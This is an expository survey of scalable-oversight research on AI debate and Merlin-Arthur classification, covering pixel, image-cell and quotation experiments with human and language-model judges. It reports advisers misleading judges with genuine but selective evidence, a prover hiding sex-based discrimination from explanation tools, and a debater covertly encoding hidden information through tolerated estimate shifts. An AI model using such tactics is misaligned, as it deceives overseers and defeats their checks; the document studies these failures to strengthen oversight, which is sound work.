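Wäldchen and colleagues stop the code from working by adding an opponent. Their judge, a program called Arthur, receives a few features of an input and either names a class or answers "Don't know!" The features come either from Merlin, which selects them to lead Arthur to the right class, or from Morgana, which selects them to lead Arthur to a wrong one. Both must choose features that are really in the input, and Arthur isn't told which of them chose.

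If Arthur takes sea as a sign of a boat, Morgana will show him the sea in a picture of an island. To avoid such mistakes, he has to answer "Don't know!" when he sees only sea or sky, and Merlin then has to show him part of the boat.

The same thing happened in tests with handwritten digits from 1 to 5. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur kept the error rate low by exchanging pixels that revealed little about the digit. When Morgana was present and Arthur had learned to resist her, they stopped using this code, and Arthur made more mistakes if Merlin could show only a few pixels.

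Researchers can measure completeness and soundness in this game by counting Arthur's mistakes on test data. They also want to know whether Merlin's features are informative, which is harder to measure directly. The paper defines a feature's *precision* as the probability that an input from which Merlin selected the feature belongs to the same class as a random input containing that feature. With two equally common classes, sea has a precision of 50%, while a feature found only on boats has a precision of 100%.

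Let *c* be the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and *s* the share for which Morgana gets a wrong one, each measured in the class where it is higher. For two equally common classes, the main theorem guarantees that

average precision ≥ 1 − *c* − *x*/(1 − *c* + *x*), where *x* = *κs*/*α*.

The number *α* is Morgana's success rate in the wrong class divided by Merlin's in the right one, among inputs that contain one of the features Merlin uses to convince Arthur. The number *κ* describes a property of the data that can protect a code from her. If *c* and *s* are both 5% and *α* and *κ* are both 1, the average precision is at least 90%. If Morgana is half as successful as Merlin, the guarantee falls to about 85%. With *α* back at 1 and *κ* at 20, it falls to 44%, which is useless because an uninformative feature already has a precision of 50%.

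### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues call *κ* the *asymmetric feature correlation*. It is large when a set of features is spread over many inputs in one class but crowded into a few inputs in the other. Their example has 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits:

| Class | Six pictures | One picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

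Each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one picture of each class, so if Arthur sees a particular trout, the picture is equally likely to belong to A or B. But Merlin can show a fish when the class is A and a fruit when it is B, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures. This strategy fails only for the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can exploit it. Arthur therefore achieves completeness and soundness of 6/7 each, using features whose precision is 50%.

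Here *κ* is 6, because a particular fish appears in one out of six class A pictures that contain fish, but in the only class B picture that does. The theorem then guarantees a precision of only 36%, which is correct but too low to be useful. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, Merlin's strategy would fail for only 1% of pictures, and each feature would still have a precision of 50%.

*κ* can't exceed the number of features that Merlin could select from a single input. This limit is weak for images, because if he may choose any set of pixels, the number of possible selections doubles with each extra pixel. Wäldchen and colleagues can't calculate *κ* for realistic data. They assume that it's small in practice, because Merlin would have to find the features that make it large, and those features would have to keep working on new images. In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision was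 always above the guarantee calculated on this assumption. This supports the assumption for small, simple images but provides little evidence about others.

Morgana's skill matters too. In one constructed example, Merlin can easily find the features he needs, but Morgana would have to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently to find the same features in the other class.

### Why Morgana's evidence has to stand alone

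In an ordinary debate, Arthur would see both sides' features before answering, which can protect a code even though it sounds safer. In an example equivalent to one by Wäldchen and colleagues, each input is a pair of consecutive numbers, and the question is whether the larger one is even. Every number except those at the ends of the range belongs to one pair whose larger number is even and one whose larger number is odd, so on its own it's uninformative. The number 3, for instance, could come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 3.

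Suppose Merlin always shows the smaller number. When Arthur sees a 3, he concludes that the pair is 3 and 4 and answers "even". An opponent in a debate can repeat the 3 or add the 4, but neither will mislead him, because the 4 only confirms the pair. In the game with separate messages, Morgana shows him the 4 alone, so he concludes that the pair is 4 and 5 and gives the wrong answer.

### Hiding the reason for a decision

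Someone might use a code to conceal discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this with census records, training Arthur to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show Arthur only one of each person's 12 features, and the training penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex.

When training did not require soundness, Merlin hid the person's sex but signalled it by showing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex despite the penalty. With a penalty about three times as large, Merlin hid it again, but Arthur was right only 45% of the time, so the discrimination had largely stopped.

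For comparison, the team trained ordinary classifiers to hide the same feature from six popular explanation tools. These classifiers still identified the person's sex with more than 98% accuracy, but the tools no longer highlighted that feature strongly.

The team had left out two features, marital status and relationship, because they are closely linked to sex. With both restored, Merlin could hide the person's sex while Arthur was right 71% of the time, mostly by using relationship. Morgana can't prevent this, because relationship really is evidence of a person's sex. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using such a feature counts as discrimination. They suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring system with its own Morgana, provided it searches as well as the company's Merlin.

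### From pixels to concepts

The original game works poorly on large, complicated pictures, and people find scattered pixels hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) first uses a separate model to describe each picture as a set of concepts, such as "small metal sphere". Merlin and Morgana then choose from these concepts. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Arthur was right 67% of the time when Merlin showed him 32 concepts, compared with 35% in the pixel version. A conventional classifier given the whole picture scored 76%. Morgana almost never fooled Arthur in either version.

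The concepts make the evidence easier to read, but Arthur now relies on the model that describes the picture. Turan and colleagues note that poor descriptions can reduce his accuracy. They also note that *κ* and *α* can't generally be estimated from data, so they use the theorem as motivation and don't calculate a guarantee for their experiments.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Merlin supplies helpful passages, Morgana supplies misleading ones, and the model trains with no indication of where a passage came from.

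### Honest debaters with other aims

Unlike Morgana, who wants a wrong answer, a debater may accept the right verdict and use his choice of evidence for another purpose. Suppose the rival who has read all 10,000 records knows of 100 false ones. He needs to show the judge only one to catch the keeper, and he picks one entered by a clerk he dislikes. The verdict is correct because the record really is false, but the judge may now blame the clerk.

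*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and chooses evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The paper calls such an additional aim a *latent objective*. If several arguments would win the debate, the debater can choose the one that best serves this aim.

They measure how much a debater can convey this way in a doubly-efficient debate, where he estimates the probability of each step in a computation. Both sides estimate by sampling, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. A debater can therefore pass on the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question by raising all his estimates slightly for yes and lowering them slightly for no. In the most stable case, where *K* = 1, a shift of just under 0.04 percentage points barely affects his chance of winning. The information he conveys grows at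 least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, so conveying most of the answer would take on the order of millions of steps. That is a lot of steps, but debate is meant for computations too long for a person to check.

The shifted estimates are slightly wrong, though the rules allow them. Holland and colleagues also give an example in which everything reported is true. A program has to find any one marked entry in a long list, and it searches one half slightly more often than the other. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but the half it comes from hints at the program's secret.

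A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the debater's average error over many recent steps. Averaging makes a steady shift easier to detect because sampling errors tend to cancel out. With a window of 256 steps, a debater who shifts every estimate by about 0.04 percentage points wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest one with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge has more to check because she must examine the whole window. The remedy also needs a correct value to compare each estimate with, and no such value exists when a debater chooses between two true facts about a bridge.

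## Experiments with a few pixels of an image

Feature debate is a mathematical model, but Irving and colleagues had already tried something very similar in a small experiment in 2018. They had two programs debate about handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of images that researchers use to test classifiers. Both programs had access to the whole image, but the judge, a third program, received only the few pixels they revealed, all of them genuine.

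### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving's team first trained the judge by showing it four or six random pixels from the pen strokes of each digit, along with the right answer. The judge then correctly identified 59.4% of new digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four, compared with about 10% for guessing. The team made no further changes to the judge, so it never learned that anyone was choosing the pixels and kept to the literal reading throughout.

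In each game, one player had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, again only from the pen strokes. Neither player had any training. Before each move, a player tried 10,000 continuations of the game, checked the judge's verdict at the end of each, and used the results to pick its pixel. Both players could therefore test thousands of selections on the judge before choosing one, which a lawyer cannot do with a jury.

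In one sample game the digit is a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest player responds with pixels from the top right, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge decides on 5.

The experimenters ran the game in two ways. In one, the liar had to name its false digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and the judge chose between that digit and the true one. In the other, the liar named no digit, and it won if the judge picked any wrong digit from all ten.

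| Pixels revealed | Judge correct on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar names no digit | Honest player wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

### Naming the lie in advance

In the last column, the judge chose between two digits instead of ten. The experimenters played nine games for each image, one for every possible false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. The liar therefore still got the benefit of the best lie for each image, but could not switch to another false digit during a game. The smaller number of choices alone does not explain why the judge did better.

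Not having to name a digit helps the liar a lot when the honest player has just two or three pixels. The liar can start by making a 4 look like a 9, then try for a 7 if the honest player uses a pixel to rule out the 9. Once the liar has named the 9, the honest player can use every pixel to refute it.

Commitment also made the order of play less important. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, hardly better than the judge did on random pixels. With commitment, it won 86.7% of the time when it moved second and 83.8% when it moved first. These results fit Kovařík and Carey's argument about the last speaker, since the version with the smaller advantage for the second player was also more accurate.

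### Why 8 and 9 make good lies

On random pixels, the judge's errors followed no obvious pattern. In the debates, most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, as was a 4 as a 9.

This pattern is probably an artifact of the rule about pen strokes, as Irving and colleagues say. A 5 is roughly an 8 with two strokes missing, so nearly every inked pixel in a 5 would also fit an 8. The honest player's best evidence is the empty space where an 8 would have ink, but the rules don't let it show empty space.

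A judge that took the sceptical reading might have done better. A player who had an 8 could have shown a pixel from one of the strokes that a 5 lacks, so a player who claims an 8 and never shows such a pixel probably doesn't have one. But this judge was trained only on random pixels, so it had no way to learn that a missing pixel could be evidence.

### One pixel of a cat or a dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website where three people could play a version with words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie to the third, the judge, about which it is. Both can tell the judge anything they like and draw rectangles on a blank canvas to mark where things are. Each may also reveal one pixel, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be sure of.

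Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest player says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar says the animal is a dog lying in the grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player objects that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel, which the honest player reveals.

In theory, one pixel is enough, because either player can use it to refute a false description, and a description that goes unchallenged counts as agreed. When people at OpenAI played informally, the honest player usually won. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information to give the liar a chance, because inventing a detailed, consistent lie is hard, though it might be much easier for an AI system. One player suggested making the game fairer by letting the liar describe a doctored photograph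 or a real one of the other animal.

The same player, who had won several games, found that the words and rectangles carried most of the information and the pixel carried very little. Rectangles around the eyes, nose and ears roughly outline the face, which has a different shape in cats and dogs. A pixel could show whether a pupil was a vertical slit or a circle, because some spots would be dark in only one case. But it couldn't show whether the animal had whiskers, because a pale pixel might be a whisker or light reflecting off dark fur.

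A pixel also doesn't help when the players agree about its colour but disagree about what it means. One says a dark spot is the nose, and the other says it is fur on the chest. In one game a player argued, honestly, that a tortoiseshell coat meant a cat. This persuades only a judge who knows about coats, and a confident liar could make up a similar rule that no pixel would refute. In another game the picture was an ambiguous drawing that one player sincerely thought was a cat and the other a dog, and each believed they had been told to lie.

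Stating exact colour values would make small exaggerations easier to expose. In the extreme case, each player could state the value of every pixel in the photograph, and the judge would need to check only one or two pixels to find out who had lied. But the judge would then have to examine two whole photographs, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. The player became more optimistic about debate, but worried that its success on cats and dogs depended on how simple the questions were.

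### Four cells out of 36

The 2018 experiment with digits compared debate only with random pixels, not with a consultancy. *my personal research agenda version 1*, a plan for AI safety research, describes a version with a consultancy. It divides each MNIST image into a grid of 36 square cells, of which the judge sees four. The adviser gave the right answer about 90% of the time in a consultancy and 95% in a debate, which the plan's author took as support for debate. A much larger set of experiments from 2026 with the same design found the same gap, but also an explanation for it that is less favorable to debate.

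A consultant names any class it likes and shows the judge four cells, aiming only to make the judge as confident as possible in that class. It names the true class if that is the one it can make the judge most confident in. In the debates, one debater names a class and an opponent tries to lower the judge's confidence in it. In the basic version, the opponent doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. In a two-turn debate, the debater shows two cells and then the opponent shows two. In a four-turn debate, they alternate, showing one cell at a time. Neither consultants nor debaters are instructed to lie.

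There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, few enough for a computer to work out the judge's reaction to each. The consultant and the debaters could therefore play perfectly, whereas the players in 2018 had to rely on samples.

The experimenters used three collections of images, each with ten classes: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also made a harder, "whitened" version of each collection, in which all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. On these versions, a program that only adds up weighted pixel values does no better than chance.

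A weak judge can classify an image accurately from only four cells. A classifier saw the whole image, and the experimenters picked the four cells that made the judge most confident in the classifier's answer. This raised the judge's accuracy from 61% to 99% on MNIST and from 39% to 70% on the original CIFAR-10, where the judge was then about as accurate as the classifier.

The experimenters measured two kinds of accuracy. *Selection accuracy* is how often the class named by the consultant or the first debater is the true one. *Judge accuracy* is how often the class the judge favours after seeing the cells is the true one. They care more about selection accuracy because they think of debate as a way to train an AI system. After training, people would use the system's answers without holding a debate about each one, so the answers need to be right even if the judge was sometimes confused during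 training.

### A stronger adviser and an unsuspecting judge

In the first set of tests, the judge had trained only on random cells, as in 2018. The experimenters varied the strength of the advisers by using *quantilizers*, programs that rank their options and pick at random from the best few. A quantilizer plays perfectly if it always picks the top option, and at random if it picks from all of them.

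Even the weakest consultant, which shows four random cells, names the class that the judge rates most likely on average across all 58,905 selections. This strategy is hard to beat. The table gives selection accuracy, except in the second column, which gives the judge's accuracy from a single random selection.

| Images | Judge, one random selection | Weakest consultant (average over all selections) | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters, four turns |
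|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The consultant's answers became less accurate as it got better at persuading the judge. Between the weakest and the strongest consultant, selection accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and by 22.8 on whitened MNIST. On whitened FashionMNIST, the strongest consultant was right less often than the judge would have been with four random cells and no advice.

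The judge's training explains this. On a few odd selections of cells, the judge is very confident and completely wrong. These selections rarely came up in training, so they barely lowered its score. But a consultant that searches every selection for the one that makes the judge most confident will often find one of them. Treating the chosen cells as random means mistaking the most convincing selection for a typical one, when the consultant had 58,905 to choose from for each of ten classes.

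An opponent makes such flukes much less useful. In a two-turn debate, the first debater picks two cells, and the opponent can reply with any of the 561 pairs of remaining cells. The first debater does best with a class that still looks likely after the most damaging reply, which is more often the true class. Selection accuracy was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher in debates between perfect players than in consultancies with a perfect consultant.

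The debaters only slightly outperformed the weakest consultant, though. Even at their best strength setting, they led by at most 2.9 points, on whitened FashionMNIST, and by less than one point on four of the six collections. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mostly kept the first debater from exploiting the judge's blind spots and added little beyond that. Most of the five-point lead on MNIST arose because the consultant in that comparison searched so hard that it hurt its own results.

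Debate looks worse when measured by judge accuracy. On MNIST, perfect debaters named the right class 95.3% of the time, but the judge did so only 89.9% of the time, because the opponent used half of the cells to create doubt. A stronger opponent generally made the first debater's answers more truthful, but it also made the evidence the judge saw more confusing. When debate and consultancy were each at their best level of strength, the judge was more accurate with consultancy on four of the six collections.

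### Judges trained on selected evidence

The theory behind debate assumes that the judge knows the rules of the game, so a judge that has seen only random cells isn't a fair test of it. The experimenters therefore trained new judges on cells that the advisers had chosen. At each step, the advisers searched for the cells that worked best against the current judge, and the judge then learned the true class. If the advisers found a weakness, the next round of training tended to correct it. The judge could therefore learn from experience to read the evidence sceptically.

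In 2018, Irving and colleagues deliberately avoided training the judge alongside the players, because this requires someone to know the right answers and debate is meant for questions where nobody does. *my personal research agenda version 1* acknowledges that judges could train this way only on questions whose answers people can check. The trained judges are still useful for testing whether debate has an advantage over consultancy when the judge isn't naive.

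The experimenters found no clear advantage for debate over consultancy. When the judge could see which class the adviser had named, consultancy reached 94.4% on MNIST, and two-turn debate reached between 93.3% and 94.1%, depending on the rules for the opponent. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy reached 75.5% and two-turn debate between 75.3% and 76.1%. Four-turn debates did worse, reaching 88% to 89% on MNIST and 65% to 68% on whitened FashionMNIST, and the experimenters found no clear explanation for the drop.

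These comparisons are less exact than the earlier ones. The judge changed at every step, so the advisers had no time to examine all the possibilities and sampled 1,296 for each image. This covers 2.2% of a consultant's options but only 0.37% of the possible two-turn debates, so using the same number of samples for both may have favoured the consultant. In a smaller run on CIFAR-10 with 144 samples each, two-turn debate was about one point ahead, which the experimenters judged too small a difference to be statistically significant.

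More search no longer lowered consultancy's accuracy. In a separate run on whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy was right 73.6% of the time when the consultant sampled 324 selections and 76.6% when it sampled 1,296. With the unsuspecting judge, more search had lowered accuracy on the same images.

The trained judge nearly always chose the class that the adviser had named, so judge accuracy and selection accuracy were almost identical. If the judge had been equally confident in every claim, the adviser would have had no incentive to name the true class. But the judge had learned to be less confident when the cells didn't fit the claim, so a false claim usually scored worse than a true one, and the adviser usually named the true class.

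### Knowing who chose which cell

The experimenters also tested whether the judge used the fact that the two sides had opposite aims. For each kind of debate, they trained a second judge, the *shuffled control*, which saw the same number of cells, chosen in the same way but shown in random order, so it couldn't tell which side had revealed which cell.

Knowing the order seemed to help when the judges couldn't see the class that the first debater had named. In the basic version on MNIST, the ordinary judge was right 92.3% of the time after two turns and the control 87.0%. After four turns the gap was wider, 85.2% against 73.7%. But the judge might have been using the order only to guess which class the first debater was arguing for. When both judges could see that class, the gap nearly vanished. The control was ahead by 94.1% to 93.3% after two turns and one point behind after four. This supports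 that explanation, although the judges that saw the class also had a different internal design, which could account for some of the change.

### When both sides may give the same answer

In the basic version, the opponent can criticise without offering an alternative. This makes criticism easy and can leave the judge with too little confidence in a good answer. The experimenters therefore tried a version that also required the opponent to name a class before showing any cells. The first debater's score was the judge's confidence in its class minus the judge's confidence in the opponent's class.

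The opponent could name the same class as the first debater. If the first debater had a strong answer, any other class would lose, so copying it was the best reply. The two scores then cancelled out regardless of what the judge saw, so neither side had a reason to choose its cells carefully. For a judge that couldn't see the named classes, the evidence was little better than randomly chosen cells. In two-turn debates on MNIST, the first debater named the right class 94% of the time, but the judge was right only 58% of the time, slightly below the original judge's 61% with random cells.

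Letting the opponent wait to name its class until all the cells were visible mostly solved the problem. The first debater now had to show good evidence in case a rival class overtook its own, and judge accuracy recovered to 88%. Making the liar commit early had helped in 2018, but here an early commitment by the opponent could end the contest before either side had shown anything.

An alternative is to forbid the two sides from giving the same answer. That works when the possible answers are the ten digits, but the experimenters doubt it would work for essays or computer programs, because there is no reliable way to tell whether two of them really differ.

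In another design, the experimenters trained a judge to say only whether the first debater's claim was correct, instead of which class the image belonged to. The judge's score improved steadily, but in ten of the 13 versions the advisers' answers ended up no better than guesses. A judge can score well on this task even when almost every claim is false, because it only has to label those claims false.

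### Random cells and random lines

The advisers in the 2026 experiments could see the whole image and predict the judge's output for any part of it, but they had no training and weren't given the true class. Only the judge had learned what a 5 or a shoe looks like. A real adviser, by contrast, might know things about the subject that the judge doesn't.

The advisers also couldn't explain anything. The experimenters tried to add a primitive form of argument by letting advisers attach a symbol, 0 or 1, to each cell they showed. The symbols had no meaning at first, but the judge could learn one. The advisers mostly used them to repeat the class they had already named, and accuracy hardly changed. In the conversations about cats and dogs, by contrast, the judge relied mostly on words.

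The judges may also have been too simple to benefit from an opponent. The experimenters don't rule out that larger judges would do better. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A judge with unlimited computing power that saw only four cells could work out any argument about them for itself. Arguments help a judge that can't do all the thinking alone, so the experimenters suspect that debate helps more when a question is hard to think through than when the evidence is merely hidden.

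Random cells probably do this well only with images. Most parts of a picture of a shoe look at least a little like part of a shoe, so a judge that averages its guesses over many random selections will usually be right. The experimenters point out that random lines from a book would rarely help answer a specific question about it, and that the average of many guesses from such lines might even lean towards the wrong answer. Someone would then have to find the lines that matter, and an opponent might add more than the one or two points it added here.

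## Experiments with quotations from a hidden text

In a series of experiments since 2019, readers of a text defended answers to questions about it. In most of these experiments, the judge saw only the lines that the readers chose to quote.

In the usual design, the judge gets a question about a long story and two possible answers, but can't open the story. Advisers who have read it argue for an answer in their own words and support it with quotations. Software marks each quotation as genuine if it finds the same words in the story. A marked quotation is therefore a query of the story, chosen by the adviser. Some judges hear a debate, and others hear a consultancy, in which the experimenters usually assign the single adviser the wrong answer half the time.

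Most of the questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them old science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The judge is unlikely to have read them, and she can't use general knowledge to work out what a fictional character wanted.

### How a genuine quotation misleads

Suppose the question is who let the lighthouse go dark in a story about a shipwreck. The keeper finds his daughter asleep beside the dead lamp and decides to take the blame for her. Two pages later, at the inquiry that ends the story, he tells the inspector, "I let the lamp go out." An adviser who has to defend the wrong answer quotes that sentence. The software marks the quotation as genuine, and the judge sees what looks like a confession.

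She can ask whether anything in the story casts doubt on it, and the adviser will say no. The software can't test that reply. It can confirm that quoted words are in the story, but no quotation can show that nothing else in the story contradicts them. An opponent could disprove the reply by quoting the sentence about the daughter.

Matching a quotation's words to the text doesn't always preserve their meaning. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) checked quotations with a tool that ignored punctuation and capital letters, so an adviser could in principle pass off the inspector's question "The keeper did it?" as the statement "The keeper did it."

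### True sentences for wrong answers

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used quotations without any arguments. The quotations came from short passages in English exams for Chinese students. For each possible answer, a program picked the sentence most likely to make a reader choose it. People then saw the question, four answers and one of the selected sentences.

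Without seeing a sentence from the text, people chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time. After seeing the sentence that the best program had picked to support an answer, they chose that answer 74.6% of the time if it was right and 31.1% if it was wrong. Right answers were easier to support, but one genuine sentence still made people about twice as likely to choose a given wrong answer.

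Programs were easier to mislead than people. In one example, two speakers discuss the future, and the question is what they are talking about. For each of the three possible answers, a program found a sentence in the conversation that made a judge program give that answer a probability above 99%.

The team also had the programs compete, each adding sentences to a shared pool to support its own answer. People who read only this pool, about a fifth of the passage, were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for people who read the whole passage. The competition may not have helped much, since readers were right 73.5% of the time when they saw a similar number of useful sentences picked by people who weren't defending any answer.

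### Judges who could open the story

Adding arguments to the chosen sentences did not help judges in the next experiments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions and to support each answer with up to three short extracts. The 194 judges could look at the whole story, but for only 90 seconds.

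The researchers divided the questions into three groups, according to how they selected the wrong answer. Judges who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the group. Judges who also had the extracts were right 72% to 74% of the time. Those who had the written arguments as well did slightly worse, at 68% to 72%. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

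In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether judges would do better if the two sides could answer each other. They added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per verdict. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the extracts alone and 72.2% with all the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

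One question in these experiments asks what an alien ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers arguing for each answer quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the right answer took the line at face value. The other argued that only bounty hunters would care so much about their captives' condition, although the story never mentions bounty hunters.

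### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, no longer let the judge read the story and recruited more experienced debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each round, the two sides together could quote up to 1.8% of an average story. The judge decided when to end the debate, and each extra round slightly lowered her score.

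Khan and colleagues used language models as the advisers. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a copy of it picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Language models also served as judges.

| Advisers | Judges | Right with no adviser | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
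| GPT-4, 2023 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The ten-point gap in the first row is barely statistically significant, and the comparison was not tightly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancies only in June, and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team. The result is more convincing because the same gap appeared in Khan's larger experiment, which used different judges.

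Both teams analyzed the judges' mistakes. In consultancies between people, 52% of the mistaken verdicts (about 13 of 25) involved a judge who failed to get the key passage from a consultant who was concealing it. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of mistaken verdicts with AI consultants, which quoted lines that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided lines that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence and often didn't get it. They couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding something, because an honest consultant would have no contrary passage to show either.

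Debates mostly went wrong because the debater with the right answer selected evidence poorly. That debater left out important evidence in 46% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael's debates, and chose poor quotations in 67% of those in Khan's.

Debaters also needed to reveal less of the story, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8% for consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that when an opponent can't refute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quotation.

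A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time she continued. A judge who declared even odds at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people but −1.24 in consultancies, so on average judges in consultancies would have scored higher by declaring even odds at the start.

Judges did worse under consultancy when the consultants were more skilful. In the 2023 experiment, people who argued for the wrong answer as consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive reduced the judge's accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive increased it. In the experiments with cells of an image, more skilful consultants also reduced the accuracy of an unsuspecting judge.

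### Finding the passage or judging it better

An opponent could improve the verdict by revealing a passage that the judge would otherwise never see, or by helping her reason about what she has already seen. Several results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the revealed passages.

Khan and colleagues tested advisers who could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer. This fits the results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges benefited from the extracts but not from the prose around them.

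Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared hidden and visible evidence across nine sets of questions. In three, the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the advisers and the judge saw the same material. In the main tests, the adviser was always Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one.

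Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. It did less well in comparison with a judge who answered without an adviser. When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, although all of them did better still when they could read the text. When nothing was hidden, most of the gain disappeared. On the five sets without pictures, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate after a debate between two copies of itself than when it answered alone.

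Khan and colleagues had seen something similar in earlier tests with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. When both sides had the same information, debate beat simpler methods on only one of ten benchmarks.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review this record in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and infer that some of debate's advantage comes from retrieving evidence rather than verifying it better. Other differences between the experiments confound the comparison. Parrish's debates were shorter than Michael's, and Kenton's tasks without hidden text tested different skills from those with it. Retrieval is also useful in itself, and a judge with a million pages to assess may need little else from an opposing debater.

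### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues then tested whether debate could help a judge when nothing was hidden from it. A strong AI model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A weaker model, the judge, saw both the problem and the solution and had to decide whether the solution was right. People who train AI systems need such verdicts to reward good answers.

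In the debate version, a critic examined the proposer's solution and argued that the solution was right or wrong, according to its own assessment. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue for an answer it judged false.

The experimenters tried three pairs of models on 976 programming problems and two pairs on 120 puzzles. They scored judges on recognising both right and wrong solutions, giving equal weight to each, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. One of these gains fell to about 7 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

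In the three successful pairs, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones hardly more often. On the programming problems, using a second consultant still did worse than debate, so the critic's benefit came from more than extra computing time.

Debate can therefore help even when the judge already has all the evidence, because a judge can have every line of a program and still not know where to look. But the critic was still finding something for the judge. It might, for example, name an input for which the program would give the wrong output, and the judge could then work through that case.

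Pairs benefited only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In a sample of correct verdicts from one unsuccessful pair, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of those that followed a consultancy but only 31% of those that followed a debate, where it tended to summarise the two sides instead. In the successful pairs, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present these conditions as a hypothesis.

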